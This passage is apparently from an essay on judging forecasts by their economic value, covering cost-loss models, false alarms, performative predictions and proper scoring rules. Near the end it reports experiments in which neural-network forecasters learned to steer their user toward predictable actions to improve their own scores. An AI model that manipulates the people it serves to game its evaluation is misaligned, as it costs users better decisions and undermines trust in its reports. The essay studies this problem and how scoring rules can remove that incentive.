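| 2012 | 2.6% | No |
| 2013 | 2.3% | No |
| 2014 | 9.3% | No |
| 2015 | 38.5% | No |
| 2016 | 1.8% | No |
| 2017 | 54.5% | Yes |

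Officials with a ratio of 0.1 would have prepared in 2015 and 2017, and the forecasts would have given them 83% of the value of perfect foresight. If the 2016 season had also been severe, they would have missed it. The value at that ratio would have been −1.0, and CU-BMA's average value would have fallen to about zero. If the 2017 season had instead been mild, no season would have been severe. Officials with ratios above 0.32 would have had nothing to gain from any forecast, so their value score would be undefined.

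A forecast's measured value also depends on the benchmark. One severe season in seven is 14%, so the 32% benchmark must include other seasons too. If officials with a cost-loss ratio of 0.3 assume a 32% chance of a severe season, they prepare every year and spend 2.1L over the seven seasons, where L is the loss from an unprepared severe season. If they assume 14%, they never prepare and lose L. At this ratio, CU-BMA's value is 0.83 against the 32% benchmark and 0.57 against the 14% benchmark.

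The measured value of weaker forecasts depends even more on the benchmark. A forecaster who ruled out a severe season every year would have a value of 0.61 at that ratio against the 32% benchmark and 0 against the 14% one. Her average value over all ratios against the 32% benchmark would be about zero and would rank third in the table of models. Gerlee and colleagues report similar results when they calculate the benchmark only from earlier seasons, but that doesn't add any severe seasons to the test.

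Averaging over all ratios causes a further problem, because relative value can't rise above 1 but has no lower limit. At a ratio of 0.05, missing the one severe season lowers a model's relative value by 3.2. At a ratio of 0.8, one unnecessary campaign lowers it by 4, because perfect foresight would save officials with that ratio only 0.2 L. A few errors at extreme ratios can therefore determine the average.

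Like the Brier score, the average also assumes an evenly spread population of users, and it gives officials who could save very little the same weight as those who could save a lot. It would be better to average over a range that decision makers consider reasonable, which Gerlee and colleagues would have preferred.

Blomster (2026), in a master's thesis supervised by Gerlee, *Evaluating the Relationship Between Forecast Accuracy and Economic Value of Forecast*, addressed the lack of data by using weekly forecasts, which gave many forecasts per season instead of one. The event was a rise in influenza-like illness of at least a given percentage, from 0% to 50%, within one to four weeks. Blomster scored the models for accuracy on the same weekly quantities and calculated the benchmark from past seasons only.

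In this larger test, the rankings by accuracy and by value were generally positively correlated, though not identical. The FluSight ensemble and ReichLab-KCDE, which both had negative average value in the seasonal study, did well on both measures. Successive weeks in the same epidemic are not independent, so the data contain less information than the number of forecasts suggests. Still, the thesis is better evidence than the seasonal study's seven seasons, and it suggests that the earlier results exaggerated the conflict between accuracy and value.

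### Equal errors with unequal costs

Gerlee and colleagues' mathematical result doesn't depend on the small sample. Suppose that the outcome follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Two forecasters state bell curves with the same standard deviation s, but one puts the mean too high by a and the other too low by a. The expected log score of either forecaster is

ln(s√(2π)) + (σ² + a²)/(2s²)

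The error appears only as a², so its direction makes no difference. Both forecasters also have the same expected WIS. Reflecting the outcomes around μ turns the high forecaster's misses above her intervals into the low forecaster's misses below his, and the true bell curve stays the same because it is symmetric.

The costs differ as soon as the forecasts lead to different actions. The high forecast leads the user to prepare, at a cost of C, and the low forecast leads her not to, at an expected loss of pL, where p is the true probability of the event. The difference is

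C − pL = L(C/L − p)

Overprediction is therefore cheaper if the cost-loss ratio is below the true probability, and underprediction is cheaper if it is above.

The ministry's wards overflow if admissions exceed 106, which has a true probability of about 30%. The true mean is 100, but one forecaster puts it at 113 and another at 87. Both state the correct standard deviation of 12.2. Their forecasts have the same expected log score, 4.49, but give overflow probabilities of 72% and 6%. The ministry opens its spare ward for €1 million if it uses the first forecast, and leaves the ward closed and loses €3 million on average if it uses the second. For the ministry whose spare ward costs €7 million, the second forecast is better, because the first leads it to spend €7 million on opening the ward and the second to lose €3 million on average.

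The result applies to symmetric distributions on the ordinary scale. On a log scale, the two errors of 13 admissions would get different scores, because 87 is further from 100 in relative terms than 113 is. An official who knows which error is worse can look at the WIS's separate penalties for over- and underprediction, which the total WIS and the log score don't distinguish.

### Cautious users and graded decisions

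The cost-loss model assumes that the user makes a yes/no choice and cares only about average expense. Laugesen and colleagues relaxed both assumptions with a measure called relative utility value. The user works out the probability of each outcome from the forecast, then spends the amount that gives her the highest expected utility:

outcome = damage avoided − damage − spending
utility = −(1/A) × e^(−A × outcome)

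A is a number that represents her aversion to risk. The larger it is, the more a big loss weighs compared with several small ones. Once the actual outcome is known, the evaluator calculates the average utility U that she achieved and compares it with the averages from the historical record and from perfect foresight:

relative utility value = (U_history − U_forecast) / (U_history − U_perfect)

The measure uses the same scale as relative economic value. Laugesen and colleagues prove that the two measures are equal under certain assumptions, including a yes/no choice and a risk-neutral user.

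The ministry's spare ward shows what caution changes. If we measure money in units of the €10 million overflow, the ward costs c = 0.1. The ministry should open it when the probability of an overflow exceeds

(e^(Ac) − 1) / (e^A − 1)

The threshold is 10% for a risk-neutral ministry and falls to 8.7%, 6.1% and 0.4% at the three levels of caution Laugesen and colleagues used (A = 0.3, 1 and 5). In a yes/no choice, a cautious user therefore ranks forecasts as a neutral user with a lower cost-loss ratio would. A Murphy diagram already includes the cautious user, but further to the left.

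Graded decisions are harder to fit into the standard model. Laugesen and colleagues studied flow forecasts for the Murray River at Biggara in Australia, upstream of a large reservoir. The forecasts started on the first of each month from 1991 to 2012 and ran for up to 30 days. The study compared a yes/no decision about whether the flow would be among the highest 10% on record, a decision with five flow classes, and a continuous decision in which the user adjusts her spending to the full range of possible flows.

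For forecasts of the second week, the yes/no version had negative value for users with ratios above 0.6, which suggests that they should ignore the forecasts. The five-class and continuous versions had positive value for the same users. A manager with a ratio of 0.7 who can adjust her spending would therefore lose money by ignoring the forecasts. They probably help her because she can pay to prevent only the damage that is very likely, as the ministry does when it adds beds until the next one is no longer worth its price. The yes/no version can also overstate the forecasts' value. After the first week, its highest value for any user was about 0.7, compared with 0.5 for the continuous version.

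Risk aversion had little effect on the yes/no decision, but for the most cautious users it had a large effect on the continuous decision. This effect appeared only when the decision concerned flows above about 70 cubic metres per second, the highest 2%. Below that level the assumed damage was small, and even a cautious user treats small losses almost as a risk-neutral user does.

Local water managers currently use fixed probability thresholds, which worked poorly for many users in the study. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.8 got about 60% of the value of perfect foresight by acting when the forecast probability reached 90%, but did worse than by relying on the historical record if she acted at 10%.

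Laugesen and colleagues studied a single river station and chose a damage curve they considered plausible rather than fitting one to recorded losses. They also point out that expected utility describes people's actual choices poorly. Their measure can fit a real decision more closely than the cost-loss model, but it requires a damage curve and a level of caution, and users may disagree about both.

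### Losses that build on each other

Both measures also treat each forecast separately, although a second heatwave or flood can do more harm if people have not recovered from the first. *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) extends relative economic value with a penalty that increases the loss when a forecaster misses several events in a row.

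A ranking can reverse when consecutive misses cost more. Suppose an overflow the ministry hasn't prepared for costs €10 million, and each further one in consecutive months costs 50% more than the last. Model X misses four overflows in separate seasons, at a cost of €40 million. Model Y misses three in consecutive months, at a cost of 10 + 15 + 22.5 = €47.5 million. A score that added up the misses regardless of their order would rank Y higher.

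The ministry should then also lower its threshold. After one miss, another would cost €15 million, so a €1 million ward is worth opening at any probability above 6.7%. After two misses, the threshold falls to 4.4%. An evaluator who increased the losses but kept the threshold at 10% would blame the forecast for some of the harm that the fixed threshold caused.

Olivetti and colleagues compared two ECMWF systems that each give a single forecast without probabilities, the physics-based high-resolution model and the machine-learned AIFS. In some southern European cities, the physics-based model was better when protection was cheap because it caught more dangerous events, while the AIFS was better when protection was expensive because it gave fewer false alarms. Changing the assumptions about compounding and protection costs often changed the conclusions that ordinary accuracy measures suggested.

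That sensitivity is a reason to include compounding, but with caution. Olivetti and colleagues used five-day-ahead forecasts of temperature and wind for about one year, in which any one city has few extreme events and even fewer in quick succession. An evaluator can hardly estimate from so short a record how much a second miss adds to the damage. The evaluator would have to base the penalty on other evidence, such as past disasters, and show how the ranking changes as the penalty varies.

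The framework has another penalty, for the trust that users lose after repeated false alarms. Olivetti and colleagues found that this penalty can also affect a forecast's value. To set it, an evaluator has to know how many people stop responding to warnings after the second or third false alarm.

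## When people react to the forecast

A decision-specific score evaluates a forecast by the losses of someone who follows it. It also assumes that her action limits the damage but doesn't affect whether the event happens. In practice, people ignore some warnings, which makes those warnings less useful than the score implies. A government that heeds a warning may also prevent the event, so a successful warning can look like a mistake.

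### When false alarms cost trust

In Aesop's fable, villagers stop responding to a shepherd boy after two or three false alarms about a wolf. Roulston and Smith (2004) assign dollar values to the story in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they respond to a call, and the wolf threatens three sheep worth $200 each, so the cost-loss ratio is 0.1. The boy should therefore call for help whenever the probability of a wolf exceeds 10%, even though as many as 90% of his calls could then be false alarms.

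Roulston and Smith add a compliance rate q, the probability that people act on a warning. If the event has probability p, the average cost is pL without a warning, and with one it is

qC + (1 − q)pL

If q is fixed, the best warning threshold is still C/L, and the warnings save q times as much as they would with full compliance. The best threshold changes if people comply less when false alarms are common. In the simplest version of the model, the compliance rate equals the warning threshold t, so a service that warns at 10% gets 10% compliance. If all forecast probabilities are equally common and c is the cost-loss ratio, the average cost is

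L × [½ − t × ((1 − t²)/2 − c(1 − t))]

The ½ is the cost without warnings, and the part multiplied by t is the saving if everyone complied. The cost is lowest at

t = [2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3)] / 3

This is 58% if protection costs almost nothing and 59% if the cost-loss ratio C/L is 0.1. The table shows the costs for the ministry's figures, C = €1 million and L = €10 million.

| Warning threshold | Compliance | Average cost |
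|---|---|---|
| No warnings | – | €5.0 million |
| 10% | 100%, as the standard model assumes | €0.95 million |
| 10% | 10% | €4.6 million |
| 59% | 59% | €3.3 million |

Under the standard model, the warnings are worth about €4 million per occasion. With imperfect compliance, they save €0.4 million at the standard threshold and €1.7 million at the best threshold.

In this version the event happens half the time, but most disasters are rarer, so Roulston and Smith also modelled rarer events and users with more or less patience. For a ratio of 0.01 and mildly impatient users, the best threshold was about 30%, and using it instead of 1% cut costs by more than half. But for rare events and very impatient users, raising the threshold saved less than 5%, because such users respond only to near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever occur. Britain's severe weather service used a threshold of 60% for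 its early warnings. A very impatient public could justify a threshold that high, but the gain would then be small.

Imperfect compliance also affects the forecaster's incentives. Suppose an official issues a warning whenever the forecaster states a probability above 10%, and an evaluator scores the forecaster by the losses that follow. In the simplest model, she does best to state 10% or less whenever she believes the probability is below 59%, so the losses are no longer a proper score. The evaluator can avoid this by scoring her probabilities with a proper rule and using the actual losses only to judge the official's warning threshold.

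Users may also misjudge a forecast because they learn about it only from experience. In Millner's *What is the true value of forecasts?* (2009), users learn by reinforcement, becoming more likely to repeat choices that worked well. This reduces the relative economic value they get from a forecast. For example, if the ministry followed model B in a random 80% of months and the historical record in the rest, B's relative value would fall from 0.75 to 0.60. Millner found that the standard and learning models differ most for users with intermediate cost-loss ratios and forecasts of intermediate skill. This is plausible because users soon learn to trust a nearly perfect forecast and gain nothing from following a useless one.

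Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, simulated 1,000 years of floods in a community whose trust in warnings rose after each correct warning and fell after each missed flood or false alarm. In one run, false alarms reduced trust over a decade. A severe flood 12 years later did more damage than in a version of the model without trust, although the service had issued a warning. Even when protection was free, the best policy was not to warn at low probabilities, because each false alarm weakened the response to later floods. A score that adds up losses one event at a time would miss this effect. Trust mattered most where good defences made floods rare, so the service had few chances to regain it.

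### Do people really stop listening?

Researchers disagree about how strong this effect is. Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, other things being equal. Sawada and colleagues also cite a survey of 640 students, which found that students' odds of taking shelter fell by nearly 1% for each 1% rise in the false alarm ratio they perceived. At that rate, someone with an 80% chance of taking shelter would have a 76% chance if the false alarm ratio she perceived rose by 25 percentage points. Compliance falls far more steeply in Roulston and Smith's simplest model.

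Other studies found no such effect. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), volunteers decided repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. False alarms had little influence on their decisions, and the experiment gave no evidence that reducing false alarms would significantly increase compliance. Volunteers trusted and followed the advice more when it included a probability, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). One online survey found that people who perceived more false alarms took more precautions.

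A service that raises its threshold to protect trust therefore risks higher costs if people would have complied anyway. In the ministry's example, raising the threshold from 10% to 59% would then increase the average cost from €0.95 million to €2.1 million.

The same uncertainty affects estimates for volcanoes. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) calculated that machine-learned forecasts could have reduced the losses from the 2014 eruption of Ontake in Japan by about 90%, despite 40 false alarms. This estimate rests on a single eruption and assumes that the authorities would still have closed the mountain in time after dozens of unnecessary closures. Ardid and colleagues recommend more cautious thresholds only if the authorities can maintain compliance and trust.

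### When a warning prevents the event

Suppose hospitals have an 80% chance of being overloaded next month if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it restricts gatherings. The government imposes restrictions whenever the published probability of overload exceeds 30%. The table shows what happens under each of four possible forecasts.

| Published probability | Government's response | Resulting probability of overload | Expected Brier score |
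|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 80% | 0.65 |
| 30% | None | 80% | 0.41 |
| 31% | Restrictions | 10% | 0.13 |
| 80% | Restrictions | 10% | 0.58 |

No published probability can be accurate, because any figure above 30% triggers restrictions that cut the risk to 10%, and any other figure leaves it at 80%. If the forecaster publishes 80% and the restrictions work, her Brier score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, although her warning may have prevented the overload. She would get her best expected Brier score by publishing 31%, which is just enough to trigger the restrictions but is not the actual risk with or without them.

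An accurate forecast would exist if the government responded gradually. For example, if the risk fell steadily from 80% after a forecast of 0% to 10% after a forecast of 100%, a forecast of about 47% would match the resulting risk. But the hospitals would still have a 47% chance of overload, so an accurate forecast need not lead to a good outcome.

Decision-specific scores have the same problem. Over 100 such months with restrictions, the hospitals would be overloaded in about 10 instead of 80. The cost-loss model would count the other 90 as false alarms, although the restrictions prevented an overload in about 70 of them. The allocation score similarly misjudges vaccines that prevent illness. The public may also mistake prevented overloads for false alarms and lose trust in a system that works.

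Forecasters can reduce the problem by predicting only a short way ahead. In a study of COVID-19 forecasts for Germany and Poland, Bracher and others chose horizons short enough that new government measures would hardly affect the outcome. But many decisions need more notice. Forecasters could also model the public's reaction, but they have rarely tested such models. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026) cites a review in which only 25% of the COVID-19 models that included people's reactions had their forecasts compared with observed data. Models with different assumptions about behaviour can fit the same past data about equally well and still imply different epidemics.

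Someone who knows that forecasts change behaviour may also be tempted to exaggerate. One forecaster interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) knew of people who would use any prediction of widespread disease, even an ill-founded one, to promote vaccination.

### A forecast for each option

The forecaster can avoid the contradiction by publishing a conditional forecast for each action, here 80% without restrictions and 10% with them. Both figures can be right whatever the government does. Climate scientists do something similar when they project temperatures under different emissions scenarios.

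Conditional forecasts also improve the decision rule. The usual rule, to act if p > C/L, assumes that protection prevents the whole loss. With a probability p₀ without action and p₁ with it, the government should act if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Restrictions that cost 0.3 L are worthwhile if they cut the risk from 80% to 10%, but not if they cut it only to 60%, even though 80% is far above the usual threshold of 30%.

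Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, worked out when an accurate conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist. Publishing it must affect the outcome only through the factors that the forecaster conditions on. If a forecast of 80% also frightens people into staying at home, forecasts with and without restrictions aren't enough, and the forecaster must condition on people's behaviour too.

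Scoring is harder, because an evaluator can only check the forecast for the option that the government chose. Suppose the government must choose between two plans to prevent an overload, and picks the one with the higher forecast chance of success. Plan 1 has a 50% chance and plan 2 has a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, the government picks plan 1 and her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she falsely gives plan 1 a 20% chance, the government picks plan 2, the worse plan. Her false forecast is never scored, and her accurate forecast for plan 2 has an expected score of 0.19. Lower scores are better, so she benefits from lying, because the outcome of plan 2 is easier to predict.

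Boeken and colleagues adapted the numbers from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. They also proved that if the user can react to forecasts in any way, no ordinary proper score guarantees honest conditional forecasts, except for trivial scores that rate every forecast the same.

### Scores that remove the incentive to steer

One solution is to score the forecaster by the user's actual loss. If a failed plan counts as a loss of 1, she expects to lose 0.5 when the government picks plan 1 and 0.75 when it picks plan 2, so she has no reason to steer it towards plan 2. But any probability that leads to the best action gets the same expected score, even if it is inexact. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a small multiple of a strictly proper score. With 0.2 times the Brier score, she expects to lose 0.55 if she is honest and 0.79 if she steers the government to plan 2. The multiple must be smaller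 than the difference in expected loss between any two actions, here 0.25, or she could again gain by steering. The evaluator must therefore know the user's losses and have some idea of that difference in advance. The user must also take the best action under the forecast, an assumption that fails when compliance is imperfect.

Another method removes the advantage of predictable outcomes. If n hospitals follow the same plan with the same forecast f, and a share s of them succeed, the score is

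(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

The second term corrects for chance variation in s, so an accurate forecast scores 0 on average whether or not the plan's result is predictable. The forecaster no longer gains from steering the government to plan 2, but she doesn't lose either, since nobody tests her claim about plan 1. The method needs at least two cases for each plan, so it can't be used for a single national decision.

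A government can test both forecasts if it sometimes chooses at random. For example, it could pick its preferred plan with probability 90% and the other plan with probability 10%, and the evaluator could divide the Brier score by the probability it had of choosing that plan. The forecaster's expected score is then the sum of her expected Brier scores for the two plans, whichever the government prefers. But the government must choose the plan it considers worse one time in ten, which few ministers could defend in an epidemic.

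*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses competition instead. Each forecaster's score is compared with the average score of the others, and for each plan the government believes the most optimistic forecast. If one forecaster gives plan 1 a 20% chance and another honestly gives it 50%, the government still picks plan 1. The first forecaster's expected Brier score is then 0.34 and the second's is 0.25, so lying worsens her score by 0.09 relative to her rival's. Even if she could steer the government to plan 2, both forecasters would benefit equally from its predictability, so she would gain no advantage. Metaculus already ranks tournament entrants by how far they beat everyone else, so such rankings may have this benefit if entrants make conditional forecasts.

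Hudson's proof assumes that all forecasters have the same information. The experiments used small neural networks that predicted eight possible outcomes of eight possible actions. Networks that could gain by influencing the choice learned to steer the user towards predictable actions, and the user's benefit stopped rising early. Networks trained in competition did not, and the user's benefit kept rising. Hudson acknowledges the method still needs tests on real data.

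### Cause and correlation

A conditional forecast can be accurate and still mislead a decision-maker. Suppose a government restricts gatherings in eight of ten severe weeks and in none of 90 calm ones. Restrictions halve the risk of hospital overload in a severe week from 80% to 40%, and the risk in a calm week is 5%. Hospitals are overloaded in 40% of the weeks with restrictions but only 7% of the weeks without them. Someone who took the difference as the effect of restrictions would wrongly conclude that they raise the risk of overload.

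FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5 for the probability that an event caused mainly by AI would do more than $1 billion of damage. The model's answer was 62% if the US legislated a pause in training the most advanced AI systems before the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. It gave the law a 1.5% chance of passing, and reasoned that Congress would act so quickly only after a shock, which would probably also bring the damage. A policymaker could easily misread the two forecasts as evidence that a pause would make a disaster more likely.

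FutureSearch now tells its AI forecaster to imagine advising the decision-maker and to compare the options as separate hypotheticals. The company considers the answers reliable only if one person is deciding, supplies the context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. A grantmaker usually meets these conditions, but a cabinet that can lift restrictions next week doesn't. FutureSearch sells the service and presents no test of whether its causal answers are right. It also says it hasn't fixed the pause example.

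Memon, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, propose simulating how an epidemic would develop under each policy. In their example, two simulations start from the same history, and the one with earlier vaccination and stricter mask rules has a lower and later peak in hospital admissions. They argue that a model that only extends past trends can't compare policies this way. A simulation can, but nobody can observe the outcome of a policy that the government rejected, so the comparison depends on the simulator's assumptions about cause and effect.

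### What officials want from forecasters

Forecasters disagree about whether better scores help officials. The executive director of the Swift Centre, a British forecasting organisation, argues in *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* that decision-makers don't care if one forecaster is 2% more accurate than another. The director, a former Treasury adviser, thinks stating probabilities is useful mainly because it reveals disagreement, for example when two people in a meeting give figures 40% apart. Officials often don't know which risks to ask about, and their staff may remove a bare percentage from a minister's briefing as too technical. A professional analyst who commented on the essay said that clients learn more from questioning a forecaster's assumptions than from the number.

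Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, goes further in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. He estimates that effective altruist donors have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without demonstrably improving decisions. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied in *Comment on Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that the institute's work has informed AI companies' safety policies and US national security officials, but that most details are confidential.

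The two sides are closer on what officials need. The institute's head finds that conditional forecasts of a policy's effects are often the most helpful, and says prediction markets have no good way to collect them. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* makes the similar point that strategists ask whether they should act, while forecasters usually tell them whether something will happen.

Most of this evidence comes from people who work in forecasting, and much of it is anecdotal. One researcher discussing Abramovitch's essay knew of no randomised trial testing whether forecasts improve decisions, but was working on one.

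Under the cost-loss rule, a change in a forecast alters a yes/no decision only when it crosses the user's threshold, so the size of a gain in accuracy seems to be the wrong thing to argue about. If a ministry acts when the risk of an overflow reaches 10%, a disagreement between estimates of 8% and 12% affects its decision, but one between 50% and 90% doesn't.
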